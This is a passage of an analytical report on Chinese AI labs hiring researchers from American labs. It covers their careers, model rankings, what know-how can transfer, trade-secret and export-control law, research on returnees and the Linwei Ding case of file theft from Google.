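Other Chinese companies have hired the kind of experienced researcher that DeepSeek turns away, and have put some of them in charge of AI teams. A head of research decides which experiments get computing power, so hiring one could matter more than hiring dozens of junior researchers. These returnees differ a good deal, most of all in how long and how recently they worked in an American lab.

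### Five careers

Yang Zhilin brought academic training back to China. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang describe him as the lead author of widely cited papers. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), Apple, Google and Meta tried to recruit him, but he turned them down, along with a senior job in Apple's Beijing office, because he wanted to found his own AI company in China. He started Moonshot AI in 2023 and recruited many of its researchers from his fellow students at Tsinghua. Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to the same year, while ynet's account suggests that he chose China as soon as he had his doctorate. If ynet is right, he left America about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and much of what he had worked on there was already published.

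Wu Yonghui worked at Google for nearly 17 years. He joined in 2008 after his doctorate, worked on search ranking and machine translation, became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind in 2023 and helped develop the Gemini models, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*. ByteDance hired him in early 2025, and he now runs Seed, its model research team of about 1,000 people.

DoNews's *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026) traces Yao Shunyu's path from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Princeton and then to OpenAI. He is best known for ReAct, a published method in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. At OpenAI he worked on Operator and Deep Research, two early agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps). Tencent's recruiters noticed him at a conference in 2024, stayed in touch for more than a year and hired him as chief AI scientist in December 2025. By September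 2026 he ran the company's model development, AI infrastructure and training data.

Tencent's Yao (姚顺雨) is a different person from the Yao (姚顺宇) who left Anthropic for Google, reportedly for its DeepMind lab.

Zhou Hao moved from Google DeepMind to Alibaba, where he heads post-training for the Qwen models. After a model has learned to predict text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. Zhou probably took over after March 2026, when another researcher, Liu Dayiheng, was still acting head. On 27 November a social media account claimed that Zhou had quit. Alibaba denied it, threatened to sue and pointed out that the account had written his name as 周浩 instead of 周昊, both of which are Zhou Hao in English, according to 凤凰网科技's *Qwen后训练负责人周浩离职？* (2026).

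The fifth, Roger Jiang, went from OpenAI to a robotics firm. Rankings of language models can't show what he contributed there.

Nobody seems to have publicly accused any of the five of taking files from a former employer. That is weak evidence that none did, since a company may not notice a copied file or may prefer to settle quietly. The closest thing to such an accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic accused Yang's company, Moonshot, and two other Chinese labs, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect answers from its Claude models, according to 字母榜's *哈萨比斯“高升”，让我为字节吴永辉捏了一把汗* (2026). Training on another model's answers, which is called distillation, can be done without a returnee.

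### Further moves in 2026

Senior hires can attract former colleagues. Yonglong Tian, a Tsinghua graduate who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent by July 2026, and 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, notes that he and Yao had worked together before. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reports that two months later Tencent made him head of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Lin Xudong, who had led similar work at xAI, has left xAI, and 苗 (2026), in *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线*, treats his departure as another change in Tencent's team. If Yao's presence drew these people, he has contributed more to Tencent than his own work, but a count of researchers' moves would list the three separately.

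Chinese companies can also gain know-how from researchers who don't move to China. Qiyin Wu, a staff engineer at Google DeepMind and a contributor to Gemini 2.5, has reportedly joined the Chinese search company Baidu to work on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. She works from the United States, according to IT之家's *曝百度挖来前DeepMind核心成员Qiyin Wu，系Gemini 2.5报告核心作者* (2026). Any measure of returns based on where people live would miss her, though her experience may be as useful to Baidu in California as it would be in Beijing.

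### Before and after

If a leader from Google or OpenAI brings much of that lab's ability, the new employer's models should climb the rankings within two or three releases. The table shows where five Chinese companies stood in late 2026. The Arena rankings, as reported by 凤凰网, come from users' votes in the week of 16 to 22 November. The last column gives scores from an October update by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests. The leading American model scored 58 in that update. A model marked "not listed" may have ranked low or not entered.

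| Company and model | Background of the leadership | Arena, web coding | Arena, agents | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Liu, trained in China; Zhou, from Google DeepMind, runs post-training | 9th | 18th | not listed |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yang, American doctorate | 17th | 24th | 46 |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | Mostly trained in China | 23rd | not listed | 32 |
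| Tencent, Hy4 | Yao, from OpenAI | 26th | 21st | not listed |
| ByteDance, Seed | Wu, from Google DeepMind | not listed | not listed | not listed |

By this test, Wu's appointment at ByteDance would have looked like a success in February 2026 but a disappointment in August. A year after Wu arrived, Seed 2.0 reached eighth place in Arena's overall ranking and was the only Chinese model in the top ten, according to 字母榜. Its successor, Seed 2.1, came out in June 2026 and soon fell behind new models from the Chinese labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

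Wu's changes are easier to see inside the company. 雷峰网 reports that he interviewed more than 100 of Seed's core researchers, found that its groups cooperated badly, and got them to share code and data and to report monthly instead of quarterly. He also settled arguments about model size. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a young researcher, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while cautious colleagues preferred 100 billion. Wu and another manager backed her. ByteDance's video models now lead Artificial Analysis's ranking, ahead of Google's. Wu's years at Google may have given him the confidence to approve the larger run. But the proposal came from Zeng, who took a master's degree in Montreal and has since spent her career at ByteDance, and the company was building video models before Wu arrived.

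Tencent's scores from before Yao took over are unreliable. DoNews reports that he found the old team had mixed test questions into the training data, which produced good scores and poor models. He persuaded management to ignore leaderboards for at least a year. He also threw out much of the training data as useless before Hy3, the first new generation of models under his leadership. Comparing published scores would therefore understate any improvement. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, told shareholders in May that a year earlier the company had thought it was aboard the ship, then found the ship was leaking, but that he now felt much more confident.

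Eleven months after Yao arrived, Hy4 scored 1,650 for web coding, level with DeepSeek's 1,658 given the margins of error. It trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 33 points in web coding but placed above it on agents. Yao worked on agents at OpenAI, so one would expect this pattern if his experience had helped. But the lead over Kimi on agents is only about two percentage points, which may be noise. His team says Hy4 still has a lot of room to improve, especially in post-training, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026).

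Alibaba was already strong in AI before Zhou took his post. By autumn 2025 developers had made more than 170,000 variants of its open models, the largest such family in the world, according to *周靖人走下主舞台* (正见TrueView, 2026). Qwen's technical leader, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026, and Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times by June. Liu, who took charge of the language models in September, has a doctorate from Sichuan University and joined Alibaba in 2021, according to *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (杨, 2026). The high rankings of Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, could be due to Zhou, Liu, work that Lin had started or the new structure.

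Moonshot can't be compared before and after Yang's arrival, because he founded it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July 2026, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The comparison shows that a Chinese company can come close to the frontier without a leader from an American lab, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Moonshot with K3. It is much harder to say whether such leaders help. Veterans of American labs lead the model work at Tencent and ByteDance, which hold the bottom two of the five places in web coding if ByteDance counts as last. Chance alone would put those two companies there one time in ten. If ByteDance didn't enter, Tencent is last of four, which would happen by chance one time in four.

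### What else changed at the same time

Companies tend to look for an outside leader when they are behind. ByteDance hired Wu just after DeepSeek's R1 had embarrassed larger rivals, and Tencent hired Yao to repair a struggling team. A low ranking may therefore be the reason for the hire rather than its result. In other cases, the same selection could make a new leader look more effective than they were, because a company that has had an unusually bad year will often do better the next year whoever is in charge.

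The companies also hire returnees when they are already spending heavily. Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), nearly three times the figure a year earlier. In May, ByteDance raised its 2026 budget for AI infrastructure from 160 to 200 billion yuan. If Hy4 is better than Tencent's older models, the extra chips may explain more of the gain than the new chief scientist does, though he might never have come without them.

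Model size could explain part of the order in the table. The preview version of Hy4 had 770 billion parameters. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Larger models are usually more capable when their makers have enough data and computing power to train them. Tencent plans a much bigger successor.

The companies also differ on distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, but did not name ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff in July that the company would not rely on the technique, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). If both accounts are accurate, Wu's team has been competing without help from a technique that some rivals used, and its ranking understates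 what he brought.

People were also moving between Chinese companies. ByteDance hired Daya Guo, first author on DeepSeek's R1 paper, to strengthen its work on mathematical reasoning and agents, while rivals hired members of ByteDance's data and infrastructure teams. ByteDance's Seed team, led by a Google veteran, was therefore recruiting skills it lacked from a lab whose researchers had mostly trained in China. If Seed's models later improved at reasoning, nobody outside the company could tell whether Guo was the reason.

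All the Chinese labs were already catching up before Yao moved to Tencent. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at less than three months, down from more than a year. A fair test of Yao's effect would have to subtract this general progress, perhaps by comparing Tencent with a similar company that made no such hire, but every company of Tencent's size and budget was making changes of its own.

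The tests used to compare models also change. In the summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2.7 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests with harder or private ones, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from three points to 12. Comparing the July and October scores directly would give the false impression that Moonshot had suddenly fallen much further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that puts models on one common scale, finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That scale is better suited to comparisons over time, though it mixes Chinese open models with those from other countries.

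### Moves from Chinese firms to American ones

Some researchers later return to American companies. Lu Jiang worked on the video model VideoPoet at Google before joining ByteDance in 2024. He helped develop the video model Seaweed there and left for Apple in 2025, according to 雷峰网. He would appear as a loss to America in a count that stopped in 2024, but he has since taken up to two years of ByteDance experience to Apple, in a field where Chinese models now lead.

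Few cases like his are well documented. Most departures that the Chinese press reports are to other Chinese companies or to start-ups, such as the one Lin founded after leaving Alibaba. That probably reflects a real imbalance, but journalists in both countries also have more reason to look for star researchers returning from OpenAI than for engineers leaving Hangzhou for Seattle.

Chinese know-how reaches America more visibly through models. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen because these models perform well for their cost. American companies can therefore use some of what Yang's team has learned without hiring anyone from it. The leading American labs don't publish the weights of their best models.

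## Working out what knowledge a researcher can carry

Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu seem to have brought their new employers only what they remembered from their work at Google and OpenAI. Nobody could memorise a frontier model, since the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. But an engineer can easily remember that a certain training method works, and a rival may not need much more than that.

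### Seven kinds of knowledge

Nobody appears to have measured how fast knowledge from AI labs goes out of date. Hannas and colleagues argue that a returnee's knowledge becomes less relevant with time, but they give no rate. The times in the table are therefore rough judgements.

| Kind of knowledge | Can it leave in someone's head? | Usefulness without the rest | Goes out of date in | Lawful to use elsewhere? |
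|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill, such as diagnosing a failing training run | Yes | High | Several years | Yes |
| Judgement about which experiments are worth running | Yes | High, if the person has computing power to direct | One to three years | Usually |
| Knowledge of what failed | Mostly | Moderate | Six months to two years | Doubtful, but misuse is very hard to detect |
| Specific training recipes | In part | Moderate | Three to twelve months | Usually not, while they remain secret |
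| Code | Only its design | Moderate | About a year | No, and rewriting it from memory is risky |
| Training data | No | High | Several years | No |
| Model weights | No | Very high for running the model, low for building the next one | About four months | No |

Weights are most valuable on the day someone takes them, since anyone with enough chips can run the model at once, but they also lose their value fastest. The best open models are only about four months behind the frontier by Epoch AI's measure, so a thief who copied a model on its release date would soon have little that others couldn't download for free. Weights also reveal little about how to build a better model. Judgement takes longer to produce results, but a researcher can apply it to one model after another.

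A lab's training recipe is less useful elsewhere than it seems, because the proportions of its data mix suit that lab's own data and model. At Tencent, where Yao threw out much of the old training data, OpenAI's exact proportions would have been only a starting point.

Knowledge of failures can mislead. An idea that failed on a small model sometimes works on a larger one or with cleaner data, so a researcher who left a lab in 2024 may steer her new colleagues away from an idea that would now work.

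Chinese labs can already learn a lot from published papers and open models, so a returnee adds the most where American labs have kept their methods secret.

### A training method that works at scale

Suppose eight ideas for cheaper training looked promising on small models, and an engineer in San Francisco knows which one kept its advantage on a very large model. Each large test costs $5 million in computing and takes two weeks.

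A rival in Hangzhou has the same eight ideas on its list. If it tests them one at a time in random order, it will need 4.5 tests on average, which will cost $22.5 million and take nine weeks. If it hires the engineer, it needs only one test to confirm what she tells it. Hiring her saves the company $17.5 million and seven weeks on average, even if she remembers none of the code.

An engineer who knew only that three of the ideas had failed would help too. The rival would have five left to try and would need three tests on average, which saves $7.5 million and three weeks.

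A company with plenty of chips could run all eight tests at once for $40 million and have its answer in two weeks, so hiring the engineer would save it money but no time. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect in November 2026, also restricts how many they can rent in data centres abroad. Knowing which experiments to skip is worth more to a lab that doesn't have enough chips to run them all, so America's chip controls probably raise the value of what its engineers know.

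These numbers are invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. If the method that works was not on the rival's list, the engineer's knowledge could be worth far more. If it works only with her old lab's model design, the confirming test will fail and her knowledge may be worth nothing.

The advantage is also short-lived. Suppose she learns the result in January, resigns in April and starts work in Hangzhou in June. If another lab publishes the method in August, her new employer will have had two months' use of it. Her ability to run such a test, and to tell a real gain from a lucky one, will last much longer.

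### General skill and trade secrets

An engineer who changes employers may use her skill at running large training jobs wherever she likes. But if she tried eight methods at her old lab and only one worked, the fact that it works may still belong to the lab as a trade secret. So may the fact that the other seven don't, which lawyers call negative know-how, because a secret can have commercial value by saving a competitor from expensive failures.

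Courts separate skill from secrets case by case, considering how specific the information is, whether others in the field know it and how carefully the employer guarded it. An engineer could learn at any lab that bad data often ruins large training runs. A list of the four kinds of document that her old lab removes from its data, and when in training it does so, looks much more like a secret.

Even an honest engineer would struggle to respect this line. She can refuse to tell her new colleagues which method works, but when they ask what to test next, she can't easily forget the seven failures. If she never suggests them, nobody can tell that she used what she knew.

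A lawsuit between two American labs shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to get its secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, focusing on a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, and Lin dismissed that version for good in June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything confidential about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)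 summarises the ruling as finding that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

The litigator Sarah Tishler, quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, said xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. The ruling protects the hiring company but doesn't clear the person who moves. xAI brought a separate case against a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

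If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its secrets shaped OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that this will be one of the hardest questions in such lawsuits. A finished model contains no record of who suggested a training method, so the evidence would have to come from internal messages and experiment logs. An American court would find those much harder to obtain from a company in Hangzhou than from one in San Francisco.

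### Non-compete agreements in California

A non-compete agreement bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving a job. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, does not enforce these agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024 the ban has covered agreements signed in other states. California courts have also refused to block people from taking new jobs on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there, an argument that some states accept.

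State employment law therefore doesn't stop an engineer from leaving a San Francisco lab on Friday and starting at a Chinese company on Monday. The lab can hold her to her confidentiality agreement and offer to pay her to stay at home for a while, but she can refuse the offer. Chinese law gives employers more power by allowing non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and people who know company secrets, provided the employer pays them during that time.

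A non-compete protects an employer mainly because a departing researcher's knowledge loses value during the delay. Going by the rough times in the table, a six-month delay would remove much of the value of a training recipe but hardly any of the value of general skill. California's ban on non-competes also helps American labs hire from one another, so ending it would make that hiring harder even if it slowed moves to China.

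### Deemed exports

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, but they can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export". The rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Letting someone look at the technology or talking about it can count as a release, according to CustomsMobile's text of *§ 734.15*.

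If an engineer in San Jose sketches a controlled chip design on a whiteboard for a colleague who is a Chinese national on an H-1B visa, the law treats this as exporting the design to China. It would not be an export if the colleague had a green card. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or to certain protected groups.

The destination depends on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, according to CustomsMobile. The destination is Canada for an engineer born in Chengdu who now holds only a Canadian passport, and Malaysia for a Malaysian with a Tsinghua degree. The rule therefore misses many of the senior people Chinese companies most want to hire.

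An earlier definition of releasing technology came closer to covering know-how. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". The current definition, which dates from 2016, leaves this out. A returnee who explains controlled technology to colleagues in Hangzhou still releases it, because conversations abroad count. But the technology has to be on the control list, and most of what an AI researcher knows isn't on it.

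The list covers AI chips much more fully than AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. Applications to export them to China would have faced a presumption of denial, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The Trump administration never enforced the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it and removed the control category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Controls on advanced chips and the technology behind them remain. A Chinese national who designs AI chips in California may therefore need a licence to see certain files, while one who trains language models there usually won't. Separate restrictions on military and intelligence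 users still apply to both.

The government went much further with its short-lived order to Anthropic in June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person in the world could access the Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't shut out only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, but its letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order, he also lifted the controls on deemed exports, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

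The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the department had also held for years that using software remotely is not an export if the user can't download it and receives no code or controlled technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

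The order showed that the government can restrict a lab's foreign staff overnight, by letter, without adding anything to the control list. But it could only restrict access, and a Chinese national who had spent the previous year helping to train Mythos already knew how Anthropic had done it.

### Measured effects of people who move

Economists have tried to measure the knowledge people bring with them by looking at what happens to those around them. The largest recent study of Chinese returnees is a working paper on natural scientists by Shihang Ru and colleagues, which SCCEI summarises. It uses more than 600,000 papers published in elite journals between 2003 and 2022 and scores each scientist by citations relative to others who published in the same year.

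To separate the effect of a returnee from that of foreign contacts in general, the researchers looked at scientists in China who already had co-authors abroad and then wrote their first paper with a returnee. Their scores rose by about 8 per cent in the year of that paper and were about 15 per cent higher three years later. Among scientists who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author, one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of about 17 per cent in scores.

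Being near a returnee may appear to help more than working with one partly because the two percentages have different starting points. A scientist who goes from a score of 20 to 23.4 has improved by 17 per cent, while one who goes from 100 to 115 has gained more points but improved by only 15 per cent. The 17 per cent is also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because a university that can attract returnees is probably also buying equipment and hiring other good people. The study adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but couldn't adjust for everything that was improving at the same time. Even the 15 per cent might be partly due to returnees choosing partners who were already doing well.

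The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and were weak or absent in the life sciences and general science journals. Some of what returnees offered, such as familiarity with how elite journals work, would raise a chemist's citations but would not improve a language model. The study gives no basis for saying that Wu made Seed's researchers 15 per cent better, but it does suggest that a returnee's effect on colleagues can matter as much as their own work, which is a reason not to judge his value to ByteDance by his personal output alone.

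Other evidence suggests that returnees themselves become less productive. Hannas and colleagues cite a study which found that output fell by 30 per cent among scientists who went back under the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, a state programme for younger researchers. Some fall is unsurprising because setting up a new laboratory takes time, and the returnees' colleagues could still benefit greatly. Hannas and colleagues also cite a comparison in which people who accepted the plan's award typically ranked in the top 15 per cent of their peers by productivity, while those who turned it down ranked in the top 10 per cent.

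Evidence from companies is closer to the case of AI labs. *Intellectual Returnees as Drivers of Indigenous Innovation*, by Luo, Lovely and Popp, combined China's industrial census with patent records and the biographies of solar companies' leaders. Companies led by returnees had more patents than others, even after allowing for research spending, and neighbouring companies patented more too. *Returnee entrepreneurs, knowledge spillovers and innovation in high-tech firms in emerging economies* found that Chinese high-tech companies with returnee founders innovated more. Companies that hired people from multinationals also innovated more, and each effect strengthened the other. The finding about multinationals fits DeepSeek, where some core staff had trained at Microsoft's lab in Beijing without ever working in America.

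VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* cites an estimate that returnees founded about a quarter of the high-tech companies in Zhongguancun, Beijing's main science park. But ambitious companies may patent more and also find it easier to attract returnees, so these studies probably overstate what the returnees contributed. A good method for making solar cells can also stay useful for years, so a returnee has much longer to pass it on than an AI engineer has to pass on a training recipe.

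The classic studies of engineers who change companies track which earlier patents each new patent cites. If an engineer moves and her new employer's patents begin to cite her old employer's, she may have brought the knowledge with her. In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used this method on semiconductor engineers and found that moves between companies helped explain why knowledge spread so readily within Silicon Valley. But a company may hire an engineer because it is already entering her field, in which case it would have cited those patents anyway. AI labs are harder to study this way because they keep many of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them.

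In 2003 Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu studied engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. The engineers were more likely to bring knowledge with them when the new employer was less tied to its established methods, when their expertise differed greatly from what the company already had, and when they worked outside its main technical areas. Moves abroad transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country. If AI labs follow the same pattern, Tencent probably had more to learn from Yao than Alibaba did from Zhou, because Tencent was rebuilding its models almost from scratch and Alibaba already had a strong team.

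## Separating state recruitment and theft from private career moves

The engineers in those patent studies changed jobs for private reasons. But China's central and local governments also pay scientists to come, and a few people take files when they leave. American officials talk far more about these two groups than about ordinary career moves, and both are hard to count.

### What the talent programmes offer

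The Communist Party's personnel department launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to attract established scientists and entrepreneurs from abroad. People who came full-time could get a one-off payment of one million yuan (then about $150,000), research money and help with housing and schools. A part-time track let scientists keep a foreign job and spend as little as two months a year in China. The plan's youth branch recruited researchers under 40, usually with a doctorate and three years' research experience abroad. They had to move to China full-time, and received 500,000 yuan plus one to three million yuan for their research.

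China stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan after American investigators began looking into its members in 2018. In August 2023 Reuters reported that the industry ministry's Qiming Plan had replaced it and typically offered signing bonuses of three to five million yuan. China doesn't publish the names of Qiming's recipients.

Local governments also compete for returnees through their own schemes. Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* lists Beijing's Overseas Talent Aggregation Project, Shanghai's Pujiang programme and Shenzhen's Peacock Plan. City districts have schemes too. A returnee may receive money from several levels of government, so adding up the programmes' membership lists would count some people more than once.

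In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee published terms from the contracts of Thousand Talents members. Some contracts gave the Chinese institution rights to the member's inventions, and some required the member to keep the agreement secret or to recruit others. Some members had set up "shadow labs" in China that duplicated their American research. The subcommittee was looking for abuses, so these contracts may be worse than the typical one.

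Joining a talent programme is generally lawful in the United States. An engineer who resigns from a private lab, takes nothing and accepts a housing grant from Shanghai has committed no offence. Federal research staff, however, may not join foreign talent programmes at all. A 2022 law also bars university researchers from working on federally funded projects while they belong to a "malign" programme, meaning one with a sponsor in China or another listed country and terms such as secrecy or unauthorised transfer of inventions. Private employers can set their own limits. Google's employment agreement bars outside work that relates directly to its business, so an engineer who joined a programme while still employed there could lose his job without breaking any criminal law.

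### Whom the youth programme attracted

Hannas and colleagues cite a finding by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang, published in Science in 2023, that scientists who turned down the youth award had been more productive than those who accepted it. Those who declined also held more senior posts. This makes sense, because someone with a secure job and a well-equipped laboratory in America has less to gain from moving.

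Shi and his co-authors also found that, after returning, the scientists published more papers as last author than similar scientists who had stayed abroad. The last author usually heads the laboratory, and the study attributes the gain to larger teams and more funding. The programme therefore seems to have given good young scientists their own laboratories sooner than they would have had them elsewhere.

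The other study Hannas and colleagues cite found that returnees' output fell by 30 per cent. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Suppose a scientist published ten papers in three years as a member of a large American team, then seven in her first three years running a laboratory in Hefei. Her output has fallen by 30 per cent, but she is now last author on most of her papers, while a former colleague who stayed in America may not yet be last author on any.

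Neither study examines AI separately, and publication counts would miss most of what an engineer from a company lab brings. The results are a better guide to returning professors than to people like Wu Yonghui.

### Government schemes and job offers

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI researchers who returned through a government scheme. The partial evidence suggests employers matter more than schemes, at least for people who join companies. Tencent's recruiters pursued Yao Shunyu for more than a year, headhunters arranged the moves the Financial Times reported, and very few of the Chinese students in Himelfarb and colleagues' survey mentioned talent programmes as a reason to return. Schemes probably matter more for professors, who made up half of the returnees in Carnegie's follow-up, because Chinese universities often nominate people they want to hire for these schemes.

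Even a complete list of Qiming's members would not show how many people moved because of the programme, since some apply after they have already decided to move. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose case follows, applied to a scheme in Shanghai's Xuhui district in late 2023. By then he had held a job at one Chinese company and founded another. A grant would have subsidised his return without causing it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one. If the second group moved to China at nearly the same rate, the awards made little difference.

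### Linwei Ding's thefts from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23, earned a master's degree there and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. The Wire China reconstructed what he did next from the evidence at his trial.

Ding's case began as an ordinary job search. In August 2020 he started writing to a recruiter in China. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies, without success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. Another employer worried that people who had worked on Google's systems might adapt badly elsewhere because those systems were so different from other companies'.

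In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. The next month Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding later spent five months in China, where he helped raise money for Rongshu while Google still employed him.

He made his first upload on 21 May 2022, the month of that call. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Copying removed the author names and folder labels that Google's monitoring software relied on. He continued until May 2023.

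Estimates of how much he took grew during the case. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* raised the figure to over 1,000. By the trial, the total was more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of them contained a total of 105 trade secrets. The trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not involve a model's weights or training recipe.

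In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Moma, Google's internal website, and suggested that he tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job". That is only partly true, because the law can also protect secrets that a person remembers.

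The two men parted in April 2023, after several large investors had turned them down. On 30 May Ding applied with his own company, Zhisuan, to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme whose standard terms were $300,000 for a 7 per cent stake. Prosecutors said that his demonstration video showed Google's technology, and that he created an email account in the name of a Google vice-president so that he could act as his own referee. In November Ding, whose company had two full-time employees and one part-timer, told MiraclePlus's investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

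Ding also looked for state-linked partners. Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, discussed investing ten million yuan if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. Ding met officials from a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing, and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank as prospective customers. In his application to the Xuhui talent scheme, he wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The published evidence shows that Ding offered his services to state bodies, but not that any official asked him for files.

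### How Google found out

Google's security system was supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop appeared in different places. It also restricted network access from China. While Ding was in China, he had an intern swipe his badge in California, and Google failed to notice the mismatch.

In early December 2023 Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to another personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

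Ding resigned on 26 December. Within days someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. It called the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his house the next morning, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, called Google's handling of the threat "horrific". Google staff said at the trial that the company's software records six million uploads and downloads a day. That volume does not explain why Google closed Ding's case without finding the older files, because it had already picked him out from those records and questioned him.

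### Verdict, partial acquittal and sentence

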